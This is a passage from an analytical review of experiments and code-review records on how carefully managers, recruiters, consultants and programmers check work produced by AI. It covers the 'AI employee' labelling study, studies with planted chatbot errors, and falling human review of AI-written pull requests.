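The main regression assumes that the F1 gap between managers at org-chart firms and other managers is the same under the tool label as under the human label, and estimates it at 2.5 points. Under the tool label alone, the raw gap was about 5 points (0.44 for managers at org-chart firms and 0.49 for the others). The regression therefore compares the ALEX-3 group with a benchmark about two points higher than the score org-chart managers actually achieved under the tool label.

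A rough calculation from the published coefficients, assuming groups of equal size, gives a drop in F1 of 5 or 6 points relative to the tool label and about 8 points relative to the human label. Each estimate would have a standard error of around 4 points, so the drop relative to the tool label might well fail a conventional significance test. The increase in requests for a second review, roughly 19 points, has stronger statistical support. An easy way to settle this would be to run a regression that lets every label's effect vary by type of firm.

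Wiles and colleagues rerun the analysis with the human label as the baseline and report the same pattern. The key coefficients are the same in both analyses, −0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for second reviews. They have to match because switching the baseline in that regression changes only the other coefficients, so the rerun is not additional evidence.

An effect of this size in this group is still plausible, and detection, second reviews and responsibility all moved in the direction the researchers expected. But the result comes from one modest subgroup, so it needs a replication that recruits enough managers from org-chart firms.

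Much of the coverage left out the subgroup. BCG, the consulting firm where three of the study's four authors work, reported in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, also gave the 18% as a general finding, and Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* did the same with the 16%. Readers of these pieces would conclude that the label affects managers everywhere, when the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

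*We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), which The Star reprinted from the New York Times, and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* both explain that the label generally made little difference. Krass adds that managers were most careful with work they believed a human had done, but the March averages don't show this. F1 under the human label was within 0.1 points of F1 under the tool label.

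### What the requests for a second review mean

After the review, the managers could ask for someone else to review the documents again. When nothing was at stake, 97% of the tool group did so. The researchers had expected this, so they offered the choice again with raffle-style tickets at stake. A manager who asked for a second review gained three tickets if she had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had found more than half. If she declined, she kept the tickets she had.

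Under these rules, it makes sense for a manager to ask if she thinks she probably found fewer than half of the errors. Average recall was 41%, so many managers should have asked, but only 46% of the tool group did. Some of the others presumably overestimated how many errors they had found.

At org-chart firms, the AI-employee label raised these requests from 50% to about 72%. Wiles told HCAMag that such managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road", and O'Donnell also treats the extra requests as a failure to do the job. That may be right, but the bet suggests a kinder explanation, that more of the managers knew they had done badly. Wiles and colleagues also scored whether each choice suited the manager's performance. In the tool group at other firms, 58% of choices did. At org-chart firms, the AI-employee label raised the share of suitable choices by about 17 points. Some of that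 increase is automatic, because the label both lowered error detection and led more managers to ask, but it still means the extra requests came mostly from managers whose work needed another look.

A second reviewer could therefore recover some of what the label cost. Suppose she finds a share *s* of whatever errors remain, and suppose that managers who ask are no better or worse at detection than those who don't. At org-chart firms, the share of errors that survives both reviews would then be

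tool label: 0.63 × (1 − 0.50*s*)

AI-employee label: 0.70 × (1 − 0.72*s*)

The two are equal when *s* is about 0.37, which happens to be the share of errors that these managers found themselves under the tool label. About 51% of the errors would then go undetected either way, but the firm would pay for 22 more second reviews per hundred managers.

The calculation may overstate how many errors a second review would catch. The errors that one manager misses are probably harder to find than average, and a second reviewer who knows that someone has already looked may relax. The calculation also uses a request rate from a game with tickets. If asking were free and nearly everyone asked, as they did in the first version of the question, second reviews would no longer offset the label's effect. About 40% of the errors would remain under the tool label and 45% under the AI-employee label. No second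 review took place in the experiment, so these estimates all depend on what *s* would be.

### Does shifting responsibility explain it?

Wiles and colleagues attribute the results to managers' sense of responsibility. A manager who uses a tool thinks of the output as her own work and checks it, as she would a spreadsheet. If the same output comes from an "employee", she sees it as someone else's work, and the mistakes seem to be someone else's too. Wiles told HCAMag that if you start calling your spreadsheet Steve, you may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. The researchers connect this to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the right to approve and real control.

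Shifting responsibility to a human subordinate has some basis, because a company can retrain, discipline or dismiss Alex, but it can't do any of this to ALEX-3 in a way that matters to ALEX-3. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI". Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, in which managers assign responsibility to something that can't bear it. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

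The managers' answers after the task partly fit this explanation. Each divided 100 points of responsibility among herself, her team, the AI system, the company's leadership and anyone else. At org-chart firms, managers assigned themselves about 9 fewer points when the AI was labeled an employee, and most of those points went to the AI. The difference between these firms and the rest is significant only at the 10% level.

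Managers in the human-employee group, who read about Alex, assigned 35% of the responsibility to their team, compared with 21% in the tool group, but found just as many errors. If managers check less whenever they can hand responsibility to the producer, they should have checked Alex's work less too. Sharing responsibility with a subordinate therefore isn't enough to make managers find fewer errors.

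Wiles's explanation, as The Star reports it, is that managers of humans assume that "if someone on my team makes a mistake, that's on me", but don't feel this way about an AI employee. The averages across all firms don't show this difference. Managers assigned themselves 56% of the responsibility for Alex's drafts and about 58% for ALEX-3's. The results at org-chart firms do fit this explanation. Compared with the tool label, managers there took about 6 points more of the responsibility for Alex's work and about 9 points less for ALEX-3's, and detection fell only for ALEX-3. The two responsibility estimates come from separate regressions on a small subgroup, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

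This evidence is weaker because managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing. A manager who suspected she had reviewed poorly had a reason to blame ALEX-3, so poor reviewing could have caused the shift in responsibility. Wiles and colleagues don't report whether the managers who shifted the most responsibility also missed the most errors, which would be a first step toward testing the link.

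These results fit the responsibility explanation better than the obvious alternative, which is that managers checked less because they trusted the AI. Managers at org-chart firms might have worked with AI agents that do good work, and the models in the previous section predict that a sensible reviewer checks a reliable producer less. HCAMag's article gives a version of this explanation, in which managers assume that their company wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. But trust should have made managers more confident when they signed, and the label did not raise their confidence. Trust should also have made them less likely to bet that they had missed most of the errors, but they became more likely to bet this. However, managers who simply found the ALEX-3 scenario less engaging would produce much the same results.

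The managers did not want to give ALEX-3 more formal power either. When the researchers asked how a company should deploy an assistant like ALEX-3, about 43% of the tool group favoured letting it make at least some decisions without a human. The AI-employee label raised that share by 6 points, which was not significant, while the human label raised it by 23 points. So the managers at org-chart firms reviewed ALEX-3's work less well, but they still preferred to keep a human in charge about as often as the tool group did.

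*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. It argues that in morally sensitive decisions such as lending and hiring, pairing an employee with an AI can make her mainly responsible, even when that is unwarranted. The two findings are compatible if they describe different moments. A manager may feel less responsible for ALEX-3's budget when she signs it, then find that others hold her responsible once it turns out to be wrong, when it is too late for her to check it.

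### Other experiments with managers

Few other experiments have put managers in this position. The closest in design is *AI as an Employee* (Meng, 2024), a trial listed in the same registry. Managers in the trial score creative work. One group sees the average score from subordinates who evaluated the work first, and the other group also sees a score from an AI. The planned outcomes are the manager's final score and the time she takes to decide. Decision time is a crude measure of checking, since a slow manager may just be undecided, but the study by Wiles and colleagues doesn't include it. The registration describes the planned trial and reports no results.

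Other studies measure whether managers would use AI at all. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports a survey experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom. The researchers showed some managers a video about AI's productivity benefits, others a video about the jobs it may displace, and the rest a placebo. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a video. Intending to adopt AI is an early step towards relying on its work, but it doesn't show how carefully a manager would review that work.

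An experiment with company founders is more relevant because it measured their willingness to delegate work to AI alone, which amounts to approving it without human review. Antoine Buteau writes on his website that optimistic information about AI's performance, compared with pessimistic information, raised founders' estimates of that performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. Founders with similar beliefs about the AI still differed widely in what they would delegate, so better information about a system's error rate may not lead managers to check its work to the same extent. However, the founders only stated their preferences and were not given flawed documents to review.

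## Experiments on how AI quality changes reviewers' effort

Wiles and colleagues gave all their managers the same flawed documents, so their experiment can't show whether people check less when an AI does better work. Dell'Acqua had tested this on recruiters in 2022, in the same working paper as his formal model. He varied the AI's accuracy at random and recorded how long people spent on each case. His experiment is therefore the most direct test of the claim that people check a better AI less, though his algorithms were far simpler than today's language models.

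### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In one experiment, 181 freelance recruiters each screened 44 applications for a software job. They decided whether to offer each applicant an interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right decisions were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

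A quarter of them worked without AI. The others saw a recommendation for each applicant from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Before starting, they read how accurate their algorithm was. They then practised on eight applications with its help and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. The results come from the last 32 applications, which they screened without feedback. After he dropped 19 people who failed an attention check, about 40 remained in each group.

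The table adds each group's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| Always right | 19 | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% algorithm, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they didn't spend noticeably less time than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm, the worst in the experiment, took 50% longer than everyone else. Dell'Acqua calls the result "falling asleep at the wheel", which suggests that a good AI made people careless, but the times fit equally well with a mediocre AI making them more careful than usual. The number of clicks on each application,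 a measure of how much information a recruiter opened, hardly differed between the groups, so recruiters with the 75% algorithm seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the worse algorithm made the right decision about one percentage point more often than those with the better one, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The paper's main result uses a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, the group with the worse algorithm scored 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the better AI made decisions worse, but better evidence that an algorithm with ten points more accuracy didn't visibly improve them.

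In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the two groups also read different descriptions of their algorithms. The group with the better algorithm read that it had been performing "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other group read that theirs had been performing "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the adjectives mattered more than the percentages. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. If he is right about the adjectives, a manager's effort may depend on how enthusiastically her company introduces a system.

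The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught. Each decision was a yes or a no, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was automatically right. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *f* the share of recommendations followed, *p* the share of correct decisions and *r* the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters rejected. Following a right recommendation adds equally to *f* and *p*, so any difference between them comes from the wrong recommendations:

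*p* − *f* = (1 − *a*)(2*r* − 1)

Solving for *r* gives 52% for the better algorithm and 95% for the worse one. If those figures are right, about seven of the AI's errors per 100 applications got through with the better algorithm and about one with the worse. Reduced checking would then have more than offset the better algorithm's lower error rate.

But 95% is hard to believe from recruiters who were wrong on 28% of applications when they worked alone. Two sets of decisions that are each right about 75% of the time must agree in at least half of cases, and would agree in about 63% if they were independent. The reported agreement is 53%, close to the minimum. Perhaps the algorithm's accuracy on those 32 applications wasn't really 75%, or the measure of following had some quirk in that group. Checking the raw data would resolve the question.

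### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Review matters most when the AI is wrong, and later experiments have looked more closely at those cases. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 758 BCG consultants used an April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half did creative and analytical tasks that suited the model, and its help improved their work considerably. The other 373 worked on a case that the researchers had designed to be difficult for GPT-4.

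These consultants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and a consultant who just pasted everything into GPT-4 would probably get the wrong brand.

Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also took a short course on how to use it. Average time fell from 38 minutes without AI to 31 with GPT-4 and 26 with GPT-4 and the course. The course was supposed to help, but it didn't improve accuracy. The further drop in accuracy among those who took it is only borderline significant (p is between 0.08 and 0.1).

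The shorter times don't prove that consultants checked less, because they were also writing the recommendation, and GPT-4 saves time on writing. If GPT-4 gave the wrong brand to most of the consultants who asked it, many of them overruled it, since most still reached the right answer. The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, so the drop of 13 to 24 points doesn't indicate how often AI causes such errors in ordinary consulting work.

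Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted the AI's errors themselves, which gives much better control. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer for some puzzles and, for others, the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little because the researchers chose the errors.

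In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their evidence is that people submitted the chatbot's wrong answer. But that would also include people who worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer themselves and then found that the chatbot agreed. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it,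 its wrong answers changed the result in about 27% of consultations, which is still a lot but well below 80%.

Overall, the chatbot helped slightly. Its answers were right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. The effect on confidence was larger. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, and chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A manager this confident in a flawed memo would have little reason to escalate it.

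### Trust that people bring with them

The recruiters were told how good their AI was, but a manager usually has to form an impression from the work itself. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether early impressions change later checking. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to review ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly copied by an AI from tables in company reports but actually written by the researchers. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then reviewed the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

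Starting with three correct figures did not appear to make workers relax. They missed no more errors later than workers who started with three wrong ones, and no measure of performance differed meaningfully between the two groups. Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues had found that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to form an opinion of the AI, and workers who failed to notice that the first three figures were wrong had no reason to think badly of it. The recruiters, by contrast, had eight practice rounds, with feedback each time and a stated accuracy figure.

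Workers' existing attitudes to AI were a better guide to whether they would accept its errors. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views later accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Similarly, Shaw and Nave found that participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Neither study assigned attitudes at random, so other differences between people may explain these results. Still, a company that wants to know which managers will approve AI work without checking it might learn more by asking what they think of AI in general than by looking at their first week with a new system.

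The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues found that the sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which did little harm to their accuracy in a task where four of the seven figures were wrong. If the AI were wrong one time in twenty, the same tendency to reject correct figures would produce many more false alarms for each error caught, and the sceptics might be less accurate than the enthusiasts.

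### Money, feedback and time

If people miss errors because checking is tiresome, paying them for accuracy should help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, on top of £1.95 for the task, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or too unlikely, to change anyone's behaviour. The workers may also have been trying already. Neither the total time they spent nor the time they spent on the instructions correlated with their accuracy. (A regression that grouped them by time did find that slower workers missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more figures that were correct.)

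Shaw and Nave found a much larger effect in their third experiment, with 450 online participants. Half of them earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Under these conditions, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20% without the payments and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A firm could copy the payments, but it can't easily tell managers right after they approve a budget whether it was sound.

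Incentives and feedback helped people solve more puzzles overall, but didn't reduce the harm from the chatbot's errors relative to having no chatbot. Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot. People without incentives solved 42% of those puzzles and 31% of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, a gap of about 12 points. With incentives and feedback, the figures were 64% and 46%, a gap of about 19 points. The increase in the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

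The effort of disagreeing matters as well as the reward for being right. Half of Beck and colleagues' workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. In a simple comparison of the two groups, their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A manager who rejects a 20-page analysis has much more to do than type a number, because she has to explain why or redo part of it, whereas she can approve it with a signature.

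Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%), but the deadline made them worse at finding the right answer themselves. In the pooled data from all three studies, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and gave the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points lower than without the deadline. A hurried manager might therefore suspect that a memo is wrong and still fail to correct it.

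### Missing more errors with the same effort

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors even when they put in the same effort. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It could affect people who review AI work, because errors become rarer as the AI improves.

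One reason for it is easy to show with a model from signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a signal from noise. Suppose that a manager examines every memo with equal care and comes away with some degree of suspicion. Among sound memos, her suspicion follows a bell curve. Among flawed ones it follows the same curve, shifted up by two standard deviations. She queries a memo when her suspicion passes a threshold, and a missed error costs her five times as much as a needless query. If a share *e* of memos contain an error, her best threshold, in standard deviations above the average sound memo, is

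1 + ½ ln[(1 − *e*)/(5*e*)]

As errors become rarer, the threshold rises, because a moderately suspicious memo is more likely to be fine. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Memos with an error | Share of errors missed | Sound memos queried | Undetected errors per 100 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 19% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 24% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 56% | 2% | 1.1 |

The manager looks equally hard at every memo in all three rows. In the last row she misses more than half of the errors because she has sensibly stopped querying doubtful cases, but fewer errors get through in total. An observer who saw only the rising share of missed errors couldn't tell this from laziness.

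Most of these experiments included far more errors than a good AI would make. About half of the chatbot's answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles were wrong, as were more than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' task. A manager reviewing an AI that is wrong 2% of the time may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, errors they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%, so most workers must have thought these figures looked right. They spent about as long on wrong figures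 (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), which suggests that they saw nothing suspicious in many of the wrong figures.

Well-written text can hide errors in the same way. In the consultant experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness on a ten-point scale. Recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they named the right brand. The wrong ones scored around 7, after some statistical adjustment, while correct recommendations from consultants without AI averaged about 6. A manager who reads a recommendation without redoing the analysis is in roughly the same position as those graders. If she judged the analysis by how well it was argued, she would on average have preferred the wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 to the correct ones written without it.

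### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also introduce errors by overruling an AI that is right. The recruiters with the perfect algorithm knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, and they had eight practice rounds to confirm it. They still rejected 15% of its recommendations, and were wrong each time. The group with the 85% accurate algorithm got 74% of their decisions right, when approving every recommendation unread would have gotten 85% right. Collins concludes that the recruiters deferred to the algorithm too little, and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

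The identity *e*(1 − *qr*) leaves out this harm. If reviewers wrongly change a share *w* of the sound outputs, the total becomes

errors after review = *e*(1 − *qr*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

By the earlier estimate, for every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85%-accurate algorithm corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and changed about 18 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones. Reviewing improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. That gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change by mistake.

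How far this applies to managers depends on how they check the AI's work. The recruiters couldn't look up an applicant's mathematics score. They could only judge it from a CV, and on this task their judgments were less accurate than the better algorithm's. A manager checking a memo about an agreed price can look up the price in the purchase order, so she is unlikely to overrule the memo if it is correct. A manager reviewing a sales forecast is closer to the recruiters' position because she can't look up the answer, and her corrections may well make the forecast worse.

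People reject correct work that they don't understand, even when they have a source to check it against. One of Beck and colleagues' tables, from BlackBerry, reported emissions from purchased electricity under two accounting methods. The suggested figure was correct, but workers had to know how the methods differed to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

People can also improve on an AI's answers. With incentives and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants solved 63% of puzzles when they had access to a chatbot that was right about half the time. However, they solved 64% without it, so they did no better with the chatbot than on their own.

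### Students, crowdworkers and clinicians as stand-ins for managers

Shaw and Nave's participants came from a university laboratory and an online research platform and solved trick puzzles for small sums, but Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. Managers probably do share the tendency to accept a fluent answer, since the consultants showed it too, and they were highly educated and doing something close to their normal work. The size of the effect is much less likely to be the same for managers. Detection rates varied from 31% to 82% within a single group of crowdworkers, depending only on the type of error, so no rate from these tasks can predict what share of the errors in a budget a finance director will find.

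Experience might make managers better reviewers. On the case that GPT-4 got wrong, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than their colleagues, averaged over all the groups. But even those colleagues were early in their careers, and the researchers caution that more experienced managers may behave differently. Dell'Acqua reports that his results came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did better with the worse algorithm and worse with the perfect one. But the less experienced group was small, and its estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

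Clinicians, like managers and unlike crowdworkers, answer for the result. The clinician in the X-ray data discussed earlier took longer with an AI than without one, whereas the consultants took less time. Shaw and Nave also cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it, much as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. But a clinician reads the scan herself with or without an AI, while a manager may never have read the contracts behind a summary, which a subordinate would have written if the AI had not.

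Workers in the experiments were also asked to check more directly than managers are at sign-off. Beck and colleagues' workers saw one figure at a time, next to the table it came from, under the question "Is this correct?" A manager gets a finished document with dozens of figures, usually without the sources, and nobody asks her about each one. She also has other work waiting. Both differences probably make her check less than the workers did.

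## Records of code review as AI writes more software

The records of software teams cover years of ordinary work, whereas experiments last minutes or hours. A team keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. To change that code, a programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. Colleagues can comment on individual lines, ask for revisions or approve the change, and someone then merges it into the shared code. The platform records the author's name, the reviewers' names, every comment and the time of each step. If a merged change causes trouble, a programmer can revert (undo) it, normally through another pull request, which is also recorded.

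Hardly any company has a record like this of how its managers approve budgets. But a pull request, like a manager's signature, is much better evidence that someone approved the work than that they checked it. The reviewers are also mostly programmers rather than managers, and they read code all day.

### One company under orders to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and logs of when each developer used the tools.

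The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

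| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests also grew, with 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310. They therefore reviewed more than twice as many as before, even though the share fell, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

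The extra reviews were mostly cursory. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but if careful readings had doubled, the number that produced a comment would probably have risen too.

### How much of this AI caused

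The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and early adopters were already far more productive before they started, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues instead use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares each developer before and after she starts using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use didn't change.

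Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 when she starts using AI, a rise of 40%, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The method credits AI only with the part that the colleagues didn't share, 1.4/1.1, or about 27%. Because developers started in different months, the researchers can make many such comparisons instead of relying on one date when everything at the company may have changed. In its stricter form the regression is

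log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + that month's level + *β* × (1 if she uses AI, otherwise 0) + error

The method assumes that without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they started using it, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since an eager developer might start using AI and change other habits in the same month. Also, 36 of the 113 developers who never appear in the tool logs opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

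The average effect of adoption on output is about 42% in the simplest version and 22% in the stricter one. Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with people who haven't started yet, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Output also rose as developers used the tools more, and the main estimate, which includes this increase, is 46% at April 2026 usage levels. The largest jump on adoption, about 86%, was among the company's 42 managers, which is consistent with AI letting people who had written little code contribute more.

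He and colleagues only describe the fall in human review. They can't use this method to explain it, because the figures are monthly totals for one company with no comparison group. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the fall came from company policy, and individual reviewers may have been no more careless than before.

Another comparison also suggests that reviewers were not simply trusting the AI too much. The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers who trusted the AI too much would likely have checked its work less closely than other work. However,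 the labels weren't assigned at random, and AI-written changes may be harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture.

Overall waiting times fell after peaking in 2025, apparently because the company let more changes skip the queue for human review. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged changes took about 66 hours or more from start to finish. Among changes that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

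### Who counts as a reviewer in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their pull requests, so researchers can compare thousands of teams. Two studies of these projects had seemingly opposite results. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI agents received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those written by people alone in the same projects. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

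Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gao and colleagues ignore whatever an author says about her own pull request. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the author is the only person in the discussion. They also report who took part, as an average across projects over the whole period:

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
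| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The top two rows add up to 74.6% of agent-written pull requests with no second person involved, close to the 79% in *On Autopilot?*. For human-written pull requests, the total is 52%, far above the paper's 19.8%. This is probably because the table gives every project equal weight, and a small project may have only one active developer. Gao and colleagues pooled all pull requests from a set of popular projects, so projects with many pull requests dominate their figure.

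In the table, the "author" of agent-written work is the person who told the agent to write the code. If the agent is treated as a tool, that person is reviewing her own work, and 25% of agent-written pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is treated as the author, her review counts as independent, and the agent-written share rises to 65%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this choice determines whether agent-written work appears to get more or less independent review than human-written work.

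*On Autopilot?* has the same ambiguity. Among merged pull requests, fewer than 2% of those an agent opened from its own account had no human comment or review, compared with 79% of those a person opened from their own account with an agent's help. Some of this gap comes from which account opened the pull request, because comments by the person who instructed the agent count as outside review only when the agent's account opened it.

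For sign-off, it makes more sense to treat the agent as the producer and the person who instructed it as the reviewer, like a manager who asks an AI for a budget and then reads it. But a comment from that person in the discussion doesn't prove that they examined the code, because they may only have told the agent to try again. They also chose the task, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

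Gao and colleagues also compared contributors by how much of the project's existing code they had written. Among merged pull requests written with AI, 87% of those from contributors who had written none of the existing code drew no outside comment or review, compared with 61% of those from contributors in the top half of code ownership. The researchers suggest that newcomers, who would be expected to get more scrutiny, may have picked easy tasks. Some may not have been newcomers, because the study didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person.

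In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, people also seem to have been selective about what they left unreviewed. Humans did not review 69% of agent-written changes to tests, compared with 41% of changes that reorganized existing code and 25% of bug fixes. If the riskier changes contain more of the serious errors, these rates overstate how many serious errors went unexamined.

Agarwal and colleagues say that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both findings could be right, since projects may have started assigning reviewers to more agent-written changes while each reviewer paid less attention.

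### Comments per line and the choice of weights

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured attention in 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They mainly propose a remedy in which auditors ask developers to explain their work. They separated out 42 high-volume accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, and divided the rest by whether they showed traces of AI use. The combined figures for early 2024 below come from the monthly data.

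| | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human, no AI detected | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Reviewed by a human, AI detected | – | 71.2% |
| Reviewed by a human, high-volume accounts | 49% | 19.8% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | – | 1.4 |

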